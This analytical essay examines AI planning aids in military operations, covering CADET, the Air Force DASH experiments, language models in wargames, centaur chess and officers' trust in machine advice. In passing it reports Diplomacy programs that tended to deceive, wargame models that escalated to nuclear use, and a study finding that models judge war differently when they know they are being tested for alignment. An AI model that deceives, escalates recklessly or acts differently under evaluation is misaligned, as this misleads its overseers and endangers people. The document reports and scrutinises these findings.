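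Bargaining with several rivals has turned out to be one of the smaller obstacles, and is within a machine's reach. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, cites earlier programs that played Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. Some reached superhuman strength in a version without communication, and later ones negotiated impressively but had a troubling tendency to deceive. A real campaign, however, lacks Diplomacy's printed rules and agreed way to win.

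### A Go board over Europe

Cain illustrated his idea by laying a Go board over a map of Europe and the Middle East. White stones stood for the United States and NATO, and black stones for Russia and its allies. He placed them to match a notional picture of each side's influence, and a simple Go app then played both sides. He inferred from the result that Russia would benefit from more activity in the Middle East, North Africa and northern Europe, and that the United States and NATO should strengthen their influence throughout Europe and into the Middle East.

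He acknowledged that the model had several limitations. The most serious is that the app contained no information about Europe, and would have made the same moves if the board had been laid over South America. Go stones are all equal and don't move, and a surrounded group is removed from the board, whereas a surrounded country can hold out for years or change sides. Cain supplied the starting position, so the advice was also largely his. AlphaGo would have played better Go than the app, but its moves would have been no more relevant to NATO. A fairer trial would have shifted the grid by a few lines, or started from an influence map of an earlier decade, to see whether the advice held up.

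His practical recommendation was more modest. He wanted the Pentagon to proceed in small steps and demonstrate basic capabilities before attempting complicated ones.

### CADET, a planner built from officers' rules

Long before the Third Offset, the US Army funded a planner that used no learning and almost no search. The company Carnegie Group began developing this planner, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), in 1996. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how CADET worked and reports an experiment from the early 2000s.

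The commander supplies the idea of the operation as a sketch and a short statement, which typically contain 2 to 20 main tasks. CADET expands these into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, fuel use and expected losses. It adds 10 to 20 actions at a time and schedules them before adding more, so that later choices can take account of earlier ones. It uses rules that the developers drew from experienced planners.

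CADET accounts for the enemy by following an action with a likely reaction and a counteraction, and stops there. If tanks cross the northern bridge, the rules might predict artillery fire and assign a battery to fire back. The developers found that going further added detail but no value, because the predicted reaction was itself too uncertain. Unlike AlphaGo, CADET does not explore alternative replies, so an enemy who reacts differently can make much of the plan wrong. When two actions conflict, CADET finishes the plan anyway and highlights the conflict, because officers often knew a way around the problem or were willing to accept the risk.

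For the experiment, the team took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises and the plans that staffs had written for them by hand. CADET planned the same operations from the same sketches, and a retired officer then changed or deleted at most 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. The team prepared each plan in two styles, one to look human-made and the other machine-made, by altering spelling, abbreviations and layout but not content. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four plans without being told how the plans were made.

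CADET took less than 2 minutes per plan and the retired officer's review about 20 minutes more, for a total of about 0.4 person-hours. The staffs' 16 person-hours is an estimate by people familiar with similar exercises, who thought four or five officers would have worked for three or four hours. CADET therefore reduced labour about fortyfold and elapsed time nearer tenfold, which is less than a comparison of 2 minutes with 16 hours suggests. Both figures leave out the time needed to enter the commander's sketch.

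CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical Army quality. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, call this "very little difference" and add that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. However, the grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. Nine judges graded four plans each. If half of the 36 grades went to each side, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points either way, so CADET's plans could have been more than a point worse or about a point better. The experiment did not detect a difference, but this does not show that the plans were equally good.

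How a plan looked may have affected its grade more than who wrote it. In their original styles, CADET's plans averaged 4.4 and the staffs' plans 3.9, which implies that the staffs' plans gained about a point when the team restyled them to look machine-made. With so few grades, this too could be chance.

A larger reservation is that nobody tested the plans in combat, even in simulation. The judges were officers, and CADET's rules also came from officers. Ground and colleagues explain that the developers had even adjusted a published formula for battle losses because its results did not match what users expected. The grades therefore measure agreement with professional opinion, which is useful, but the judges and the program could easily make the same mistakes.

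In a second trial, at Fort Leavenworth, eight officers used CADET and other aids while eight worked by hand, and the aided team finished much faster with plans of similar quality. With only one team on each side, this is weak evidence. The CADET work also found that officers had difficulty following its timetables, although the layout was standard, and this may be the more useful finding. Kott and colleagues suspected that the layout is mainly shorthand for a planner's own thinking and works less well for presenting someone else's. If so, a staff checking a machine-made plan is at a disadvantage compared with a staff that wrote its own.

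### Language models as planners

Unlike CADET, a language model does not need a rule for every class of action, which is a large part of why planning software has changed so much since CADET. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems.

When a language model drafts a crossing plan, the software around it first assembles a prompt from the commander's intent, the units available, the terrain, recent reports and any relevant doctrine. The model then writes its working, followed by the plan, one token at a time, each depending on all the text before it. It may also call other programs, such as a route planner that calculates march times or a database that holds the bridge's load limit, and use the results to revise its draft. A staff officer then edits the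 plan or asks for changes in ordinary language.

A language model is far more flexible than CADET because it can use a patrol's report as written. But predicting text does not ensure that the bridge will bear the tanks, so the system still needs the load-limit database, the route planner and officers to check the result. The model's ranking of its plans reflects an average of simulated outcomes, like AlphaGo's Q, only if the designers have connected it to a simulator.

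A long list of drafts can also be less varied than it looks. If the model picks the northern bridge nine times out of ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten independent drafts will all use it. A staff that wants real alternatives has to ask for them, for example by requiring one plan that avoids the northern bridge.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each takes about two weeks and covers a small part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. The published results do not separate tools that used language models from other software, so they are evidence about AI planners in general.

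The first experiment, in the first half of 2025, was about which actions against a target are possible, permissible and desirable. Aerospace America, a trade magazine, reported that average decision time fell sevenfold. The second, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a known target. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write their tools. Battle managers often sat beside the programmers and suggested corrections, so the tools were well fitted to the scenario by the end.

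Officials gave differing accounts of the results. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster than people and produced thirty times as many, with similar error rates. The official release, U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, also described accuracy as "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the same team, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the machines produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that the machines' plans were not all viable.

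The reported speeds are hard to reconcile. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than sixteen minutes, and Breaking Defense calculated a factor of 400 by counting plans per minute, but Ohlund's figure was a factor of sixteen. He may have included the time people need to take in a recommendation, but neither official explained the gap.

Their statements about errors can both be true. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Ohlund also said that about 70 per cent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid, and at 90 per cent, 30 would be. A human crew would offer three plans and, at the same 70 per cent rate, get about one wrong.

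The type of error also matters. General Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor matched to a target in cloudy weather, which a tired officer could easily miss. The tools ranked their recommendations, so bad options near the bottom of the list may do little harm. The officials did not give the share of valid plans among the top few, which would be the most informative figure.

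In September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel took part in a third experiment, which required fuller courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, refuelling and jamming that an attack might need. According to Henley's official release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

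This is the strongest published result for machine planning, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Henley does not give the share for the other tools or for the best human crew. Ohlund raised further cautions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people often forgot or misremembered when they had to act. The company behind the best tool had cleaned all the data beforehand. Ohlund did not consider any of the tools ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

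The September simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Weather was behind the error that General Claude described from the July experiment. The 97 per cent therefore comes from an experiment that only partly tested a known weakness. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning fabricated or irrelevant output. That is encouraging, but a plan with no invented facts can still use the wrong sensor for the conditions.

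In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH that linked three functions: identifying possible actions, matching weapons and building courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' tools. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. The team had had a week's practice, which must account for some of the improvement. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results. He did not say what share of the plans were usable.

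A tool's error rate matters more when its output feeds another tool. If each of three tools were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, about 91 per cent of the final plans would be free of error. Over 13 steps, the figure would be about 67 per cent. People checking between steps would catch some of the mistakes but would slow the process.

The Air Force ran another DASH in the summer of 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew and rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or errors. In it, Ohlund says the programme is moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require people to weigh trade-offs.

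### Language models in wargames

Judges cannot simply count the invalid plans on problems of that kind, so researchers have put language models into wargames and compared the models' choices with those of experts or other models. Armed forces are likely to take a growing interest in such work. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction, made on 30 November 2026, that AI would transform military wargames in the years ahead.

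According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2024 comparison found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were also highly susceptible to how the scenario was framed, and could not model meaningful differences between opponents. Greater aggression is not necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows the right move in a crisis that never took place. Susceptibility to framing is a clearer fault, because two officers could each describe the same situation accurately and receive different advice.

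Much of the other work compares models with one another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews an experiment in which language models played eight countries, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated during a game. The paper also reviews a test of seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Without people playing the same games, these comparisons cannot establish that a human cabinet would have shown more restraint.

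Newer models reason much better than those did, but strategic tendencies may change more slowly than reasoning ability. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even where this proved disastrous, and Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. *AI Arms and Influence* found "striking parallels" to these patterns in its own simulated nuclear crises, although the tournaments had used an earlier generation of models.

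If that pattern holds in military planning, the choice of supplier affects how much risk a recommended plan accepts. Given the same facts and the same statement of intent, one company's model might recommend a bold northern crossing to a brigade, and another's a cautious southern one. This is the same problem as values in the filter, except that here no engineer wrote down a ratio that the staff could inspect.

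Testing for such tendencies is difficult because a model's judgments about war can depend on whether it is being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states. A wargame that a model can recognise as an evaluation may therefore be a poor guide to its advice in a headquarters. A staff could at least check for framing effects by submitting the crossing twice as an ordinary request, with the same facts, calling the force on the far bank "defenders" in one version and "aggressors" in the other. If the recommended site changes, the staff should not rely on either answer until it has compared the two sites itself.

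## Whether commander and machine together outperform either alone

A staff that compares a program's answer with its own expects the two together to do better than either alone. This expectation was central to the Third Offset, and Robert Work supported it with a story about chess. The story is mostly true, but it supports a narrower claim than the one he made, and chess engines have since improved so much that chess is now weak evidence for his claim.

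### Work's chess story

In freestyle chess, players may consult computers and each other during the game. Enthusiasts call a person who plays with a computer a "centaur", after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. When Work explained the offset to the Army War College, he described *Average Is Over*, a book by the economist and chess player Tyler Cowen, according to *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*.

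Work later told the story in several versions. In London in September 2015, Defense News reported, he said that "in 70 percent of the time" a human and machine working together would routinely beat humans and machines working alone. In November, according to the Department of Defense transcript *Reagan Defense Forum*, he said that two amateurs with three personal computers had won a $20,000 tournament in 2005 "against a field of supercomputers and grandmasters". In his December speech, he said the amateurs had beaten chess champions, grandmasters and the machines.

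Two amateurs did win. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) names them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, and some of the grandmasters in the field had ratings about 1,000 points higher. The first prize was $10,000, half of Work's figure. More importantly, the grandmasters had computers too. In the final, the amateurs won one game and drew three against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with another strong player and with computers of his own. Both sides were centaurs, so the result is no evidence that centaurs beat machines.

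The evidence for that comes from earlier rounds. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines with special chess hardware, one with 16 processors and the other with 32, both went out before the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that one program did reach the quarter-finals without human help, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it. These results make it likely that a skilled person could improve on the best engines of 2005. But a few games at one event cannot establish a rate of 70 per cent, and Work gave no source for the figure. It is also unclear whether he meant a share of games or of tournaments.

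Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), which describes the tournament, contains no such figure. Kasparov, a former world champion who had devised computer-assisted chess in the 1990s, thought the amateurs won because their "better process" for working with their computers outweighed the grandmasters' understanding of chess and the faster machines of other entrants. In his account, a strong player with a machine and a worse process lost, so pairing a good officer with a good program would not be enough.

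Cramton and Stephen described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from experience or because their programs agreed on them. Each player then explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones across programs, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each program judged particular kinds of position, and Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of practice games. In their one win against Dobrov, they rejected a move that nearly all the engines ranked first, because another move did more to hinder the only plan they thought made sense for him. They said their main weakness was very complex positions, which they often could not solve in the time allowed.

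A brigade staff could copy much of this by running programs from two suppliers, keeping a short list of plans and having different officers examine each one. The practice games would be harder to copy. Each ended in a clear result, and together they taught the amateurs where their programs tended to go wrong.

### Engines since 2005

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former colleague of Work's at a Washington think tank, wrote in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) that mixed teams of people and machines already played the best chess and would also prove the best in combat. The claim about chess was already doubtful. By 2013 Cowen, whose book Work had cited, was among those who found it hard to see any major advantage for mixed teams over engines alone and did not expect one to last. In a 2017 freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, an engine came first and the best mixed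 team came third.

Correspondence chess gives people a better chance to contribute, because they have days to think about each move and may use engines. Even there the human share has shrunk. In 1996, Edwards won a strong event with nine more wins than losses. When he won the world title, shortly before writing *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he had only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a single win. Edwards attributes this to neural-network engines, which had spread in the two years before he wrote. As late as 2017, he had beaten the Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move whose strength both people and engines had missed.

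These draws show that centaurs can no longer beat each other, but people may still contribute something useful. If excellent play by both sides leads to a draw, that contribution may not affect the result. The general trend still counts against Work's argument, because a better engine leaves fewer mistakes for a person to correct, while the person can still replace a good move with a worse one.

### The arithmetic of two opinions

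Suppose that exactly one of the two river crossings is the right choice, and that over many such decisions the commander picks correctly 70 per cent of the time and the program 80 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the commander is no more likely to be wrong when the program is wrong. In 100 decisions, on average:

- both are right in 56 (0.7 × 0.8);
- only the program is right in 24 (0.3 × 0.8);
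- only the commander is right in 14 (0.7 × 0.2);
- both are wrong in 6 (0.3 × 0.2).

The commander and the machine disagree in 38 of the 100 decisions, and because there are only two sites, one of them must be right each time. Collaboration is attractive because a commander who always knew which one was right would choose correctly in 94 of the 100 decisions, far more than either could alone.

However, the program alone would get 80 right. If the commander sides with the right answer in a share *q* of the disagreements, the team gets 56 + 38*q* right, which is more than 80 only if *q* is greater than 24/38, or about 63 per cent. With a commander who tossed a coin at each disagreement, the team would average 75.

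The program is also right in 63 per cent of the cases where the two disagree. A commander who always defers to it matches that figure and adds nothing. To improve on the program, the commander has to overrule it sometimes and be right in more than half of those cases. This is difficult because the commander's own first choice is right in only 37 per cent of the disagreements, and the commander has to recognise which ones those are. A patrol report that has not reached the program is a good reason to overrule it, and a better one than strong confidence, since people often misjudge when to rely on a machine.

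The assumption that the commander and the program make errors independently is optimistic. The next table keeps the commander's accuracy at 70 per cent and the program's at 80 per cent, and changes only how often both are wrong about the same decision.

| Both wrong, per 100 | Disagreements | Best possible team score | Share of disagreements to get right to beat the program | How often they are right when they agree |
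|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | over 60% | 100% |
| 6 (independent) | 38 | 94 | over 63% | 90% |
| 15 | 20 | 85 | over 75% | 81% |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | impossible | 78% |

As the commander's and the program's errors overlap more, the team has less to gain and the commander needs better judgment to gain it. In the last row, the commander is wrong every time the program is, so even always choosing the better of their two answers would only match the program's score. Agreement also becomes less informative. When both choose the northern bridge in that row, their shared answer is right slightly less often than the program's answers are overall, though the commander may find it reassuring that the program chose the same bridge independently.

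Commanders and programs can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Both may rely on the same drone footage and mistake dummy guns for real ones. The program may have learned from plans written by officers with the commander's training, much as CADET's rules came from experienced planners. The commander may also see the program's recommendation before forming a view and be influenced by it. Writing down a choice before seeing the recommendation would take a few minutes and prevent that influence, but the dummy guns could still fool both.

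Real planning usually involves more than two options, so the commander and the program can disagree and both be wrong. Even perfect judgment about which one to believe would therefore not always lead to a good plan.

### What experiments have found

The most cited evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the review used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23).

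Teams showed a loss in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and a gain in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images (0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was too large to put down to chance.

The relative strength of the partners made an even larger difference. The team beat both partners when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The reviewers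 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

In the hotel-review task, participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to beat the AI. By a rough estimate that assumes independent errors, they sided with the right answer in about 60 per cent of disagreements and needed to do so in about 69 per cent.

For a brigade staff, choosing a crossing is a decision task, while drafting the plan for it is closer to a creation task. The review therefore suggests that people and software may work better together on drafting the plan than on choosing the crossing. The older control experiment suggests the opposite, since people and a machine did worst when they generated options jointly. Neither study used military staffs, so an army has little reason to treat either result as a rule.

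The review's comparison is also demanding. It sets the team against whichever did better alone in each experiment, the human or the AI, and researchers can identify that only after measuring both. A commander often has to act without knowing whether the staff or the program is better at the problem. The higher of two measured scores is also more likely to have been raised by chance, so when people and AI are closely matched, the team's true shortfall may be somewhat smaller than the measured one.

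Most of those experiments predated capable language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35).

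The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. It does not show that teams have got worse since the first review, because the margins of error overlap and the studies differ. It does suggest that better models have not solved the problem. This is to be expected, because overruling a program is more often a mistake when the program is more often right. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in their data are probably weaker than those an army could buy in late 2026. The gap may well have widened on decision tasks where AI was already ahead.

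More hopefully, teams did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits Kasparov's emphasis on process and the case for dividing a decision into parts instead of having an officer approve or reject a finished answer. The 2024 review had found only three experiments with a fixed division of this kind, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The larger data set is better evidence, but the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also checked their AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage.

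Human and machine opinions can be combined without anyone having to judge when the machine is right. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people's diagnoses with those of several AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone. The explanation given is that people and AI made systematically different errors, which cancelled out.

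A simple vote at the crossing shows why this can work. Suppose the commander and a deputy are each right 70 per cent of the time, the program is right 80 per cent of the time, and all three err independently. The majority is then right about 83 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the program alone. If the two officers always think alike, they outvote the program every time and the figure falls to 70 per cent. Armies train officers to think alike in many respects, so the diagnostic result may not carry over. Commanders are also unlikely to accept a vote as binding, though they could treat a lopsided one as a reason to look again.

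The published figures from the Air Force's DASH experiments compare people's plans with software's plans. They do not measure how much an officer adds by choosing among the software's plans, so they do not show whether commander and machine together outperform either alone.

The relevant comparison depends on whether the machine could act alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that comparing a team with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If policy requires an officer to choose the crossing, the useful question is whether the officer chooses better with the program than without it, and the experiments suggest that the answer is usually yes. Comparing the team with the AI alone then gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by requiring an officer to choose, a loss that a government may accept but should not assume to be zero.

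### Centaurs in war

Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, examined Work's plan in *Man, the Machine, and War*, published in War on the Rocks. He thought the idea was neither foolish nor new. In 1960 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had proposed a "symbiosis" in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work, and planning a battle was one of his examples. Elkus also agreed that full automation should be ruled out, because replacing people tends to create unintended problems.

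He questioned whether the partnership would work. The limits of human attention and understanding would show up at the interface between operator and machine. The software was narrow and often brittle, so it could fail badly outside familiar conditions. He warned against putting "volatile combinations" of operators and software on the front line without deciding how much risk was acceptable. Bureaucratic inertia might also stop the effort, and rivals could respond in kind because much of the technology was commercial.

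Elkus's most useful point is that a centaur can succeed only if existing practices and doctrine are put into a form that a machine can process, and if each half learns how the other "thinks" and acts. Cramton and Stephen did something close to this with their chess programs. Elkus's complaint about brittleness applies less now, because current models handle unfamiliar material far better than the software of 2015 did, but an officer still needs to know where a particular model tends to fail.

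The best defence of the centaur idea rests on the nature of war rather than on chess. Scharre told Breaking Defense, in *Centaur Army*, that a team could combine "machine precision and reliability, human robustness and flexibility". At the Reagan forum, Work argued that automated systems use algorithms based on old data, while a thinking adversary constantly changes strategy. Unlike chess or Go, war is open-ended, with an enemy who hides and deceives and no agreed score. On this view, engines overtook centaurs in chess because the game is closed, and commanders will continue to notice things that their programs miss.

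The strongest part of this defence is that war is open-ended. If a program fails mainly on new situations and an officer mainly on long, tedious calculations, their errors will rarely coincide, which gives a team the most to gain. How long this difference will last is uncertain. A language model can already use a patrol's report as written, which removes one of the most common reasons an officer would know something the program does not.

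The enemy's ability to react is a less reliable reason to expect commander and machine together to outperform either alone. An officer may spot a trap designed around the program's habits, but good dummy guns will fool both officer and program. Hidden information doesn't give people a permanent advantage over machines either. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that poker programs were already doing better and better against strong players, even though bluffing and hidden cards might seem to keep the game safe from computers.

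The lack of an agreed score may even count against pairing commander and machine. It makes it hard to prove that the program is better, which is a reason for caution about handing over the decision. But it also deprives officers of the feedback they would need to learn when to overrule the program, since a commander who chooses the southern crossing never finds out what would have happened in the north.

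Scharre and Work both expected American personnel to be the advantage that rivals would find hardest to copy. Kasparov's own experience suggests that computers could weaken that advantage. In 1998 he beat the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. A month later, when each had a computer to consult, they drew 3–3, and Kasparov wrote that the machine had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics. This was one short match, and the players had little time to consult their computers. But if something similar happened in war, good decision aids on both sides would narrow the gap between better and worse officers, and any lasting advantage would have to come from skill in working with the software.

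The prediction that human-machine teams will win has remained popular. Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Human, Strong Force*, argued that the force that best uses algorithms "to augment human decision-making" will win future conflicts. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, reported that many top American commanders expect such teams to provide an essential advantage. Both are forecasts, and neither compares a team with the same software working alone.

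To find out whether a commander and a machine do better together on a particular task, an army could give the same problems to officers alone, software alone and both together. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a team that is right 85 per cent of the time from a program that is right 80 per cent of the time takes about 900 scored decisions for each. That is feasible for routing supply trucks or matching weapons to targets in a simulator. No army will have 900 comparable river crossings to score, so the case for keeping a commander in decisions of that kind cannot rest on a measured gain in accuracy and must rest largely on other grounds, such as who has the authority to risk the lives involved.

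## How officers come to trust or distrust machine advice

A commander choosing between a program's answer and the staff's rarely knows how often the program has been right on similar problems, so the choice depends heavily on trust, which may have little to do with the program's record. In chapter 10 of White's volume, Eric Van Den Bosch tried to explain where such trust comes from. He expected future battles to strain people's ability to recognise, decide and act in time, and he wanted the Army to develop leaders who could depend on machines without giving up command to them.

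### Van Den Bosch's account

Van Den Bosch describes trust as a relation between a trustor and a trustee, the person or thing the trustor depends on. Trust depends more on how the trustor perceives the trustee's integrity, intent, abilities and results than on their true level. That perception depends on the trustor's propensity to trust, a general readiness that comes from biases, beliefs and experience.

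Suppose a program gives two commanders the same recommendation to cross in the north. One lost half a company in an exercise after following a faulty route planner, and the other has never had a bad result. On this account, they will trust the program to different degrees, although it is equally trustworthy for both.

He then describes three kinds of leader. A "no trust" leader hesitates, loses opportunities and gives the enemy openings. An "absolute trust" leader looks effective but has handed over the job of leading. A "prudent trust" leader gets the benefits of trust, mainly faster decisions at lower cost, and stays in charge.

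Van Den Bosch says people trust a machine as far as they are confident that it can do the task at least as well as they could. Their trust also depends on how well they feel they can control it. A commander with long experience of river crossings would therefore expect more from a program that plans them than a novice would, and either might accept its plan more readily if they could halt the column.

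The evidence for these ideas is very uneven. The four qualities and the propensity to trust come from a 2014 Army white paper on trust between soldiers and their leaders. The claims about the benefits of high trust come from *The Speed of Trust*, a 2006 management book by Stephen M. R. Covey and Rebecca Merrill. Van Den Bosch cites nothing for the three kinds of leader, and for confidence and control he cites a doctoral thesis on controlling mobile robots.

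Confidence in the machine has the best experimental support. Chien, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation*, summarise earlier studies in which operators' trust rose when automation performed reliably and fell when it did not. Operators who lost trust tended to ignore the automation or switch it off.

A feeling of control is a less reliable guide. In chapter 12 of White's volume, James Boggess cites a study of investment decisions in which people took more risk the more familiar they were with their decision support system. The researchers attributed this overconfidence to illusions of knowledge and control. A commander who can adjust every setting in the crossing program may trust its plan more without having improved it.

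The weak point of Van Den Bosch's account is that he does not say how a leader could tell, before seeing the result, whether trust in a particular recommendation is "prudent" or excessive. Integrity and intent are also harder to judge in software than in a colleague. At the crossing, an officer would have to judge whether the program is working toward the commander's aim of being across by dawn or some substitute from its training, and he or she cannot tell that from a screen.

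### The Defense Science Board's barriers

Van Den Bosch took his obstacles to trust from the six named by the Defense Science Board and grouped them under inputs, processing and outputs. Inputs differ because a machine may have sensors and data that the people working with it lack. The two then start from different assumptions about the situation and could disagree even if both reason well. At the river, the program may have radio intercepts that no officer has read, while an engineer who has walked the southern bank knows how soft the ground is.

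An officer and a machine may also reason differently. The Board observed that some algorithms reach decisions by a strikingly different path from a human's. Van Den Bosch added that a person and a machine may weight the same inputs differently, because a person may give great weight to one significant experience. A commander who once watched a floating bridge break up under shellfire may refuse the southern site because of it, while the program would treat the event as one record among hundreds. The program's weighting is better if those hundreds of crossings resemble tonight's, but the commander's may be better if only the remembered crossing does.

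The Board complained that pointing and clicking with a mouse is too slow when time is short, and recommended natural language and better visual displays. Van Den Bosch agreed that these would make the exchange richer, but warned that they could also paralyse a person with large amounts of complex information. Language models have since made slow interaction much less of a problem, but they have probably made the overload worse. A staff officer can now ask the crossing program anything in plain words, but may receive six fluent pages with only ten minutes left to decide.

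The Board listed several other barriers to trust. A machine may fail to detect that it is working outside the conditions it was built for, or that an enemy is feeding it false satellite-positioning data. The people working with it may be unable to see what it is doing, predict what it will do, redirect it or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. It may keep learning after it has been approved. It may also be pursuing a different goal from its operators. The Board cited airliner accidents of the 1990s in which, for instance, the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was breaking off the landing.

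Several of these are good reasons for distrust. If false satellite positions have corrupted the program's route timings, an officer is right to doubt them, and a more pleasant interface would only make that officer easier to mislead. The Board also proposed giving operators a record of the system's training and experience, comparable to a soldier's service record. This is more promising than a better display because an accurate record would raise trust in a good system and lower it in a poor one.

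### Whether American culture is an advantage

Van Den Bosch also argued that the United States has a cultural advantage in adopting autonomous systems. He relied on a theory that sorts cultures into three groups. In dignity cultures, common in North America and Western Europe, people judge their own worth, rely on law and tend to trust others until they have a reason not to. In face cultures, common in East Asia, stable hierarchies and social norms support high trust within a group and low trust outside it. In honor cultures, which the theory places in the Middle East and Latin America, hierarchies are unstable and trust takes longer to build.

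His evidence was a 2016 experiment by Chien and colleagues. They recruited 360 students, 120 from one university in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, to represent dignity, face and honor cultures respectively. None had experience of air traffic control. Each student directed five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions, one at twice the speed of the other. They had to find and attack targets while keeping the drones away from each other and from threats.

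A target finder marked suspected targets in the drones' images. Its red alarms were right 80 per cent of the time, while its less certain yellow warnings were right 80 per cent of the time for half the students and 20 per cent for the rest. Most students also had a second aid that highlighted dangerous paths, rerouted the drones, or did both. The students rated their trust in automation before the first session and their trust in the specific aids after each one.

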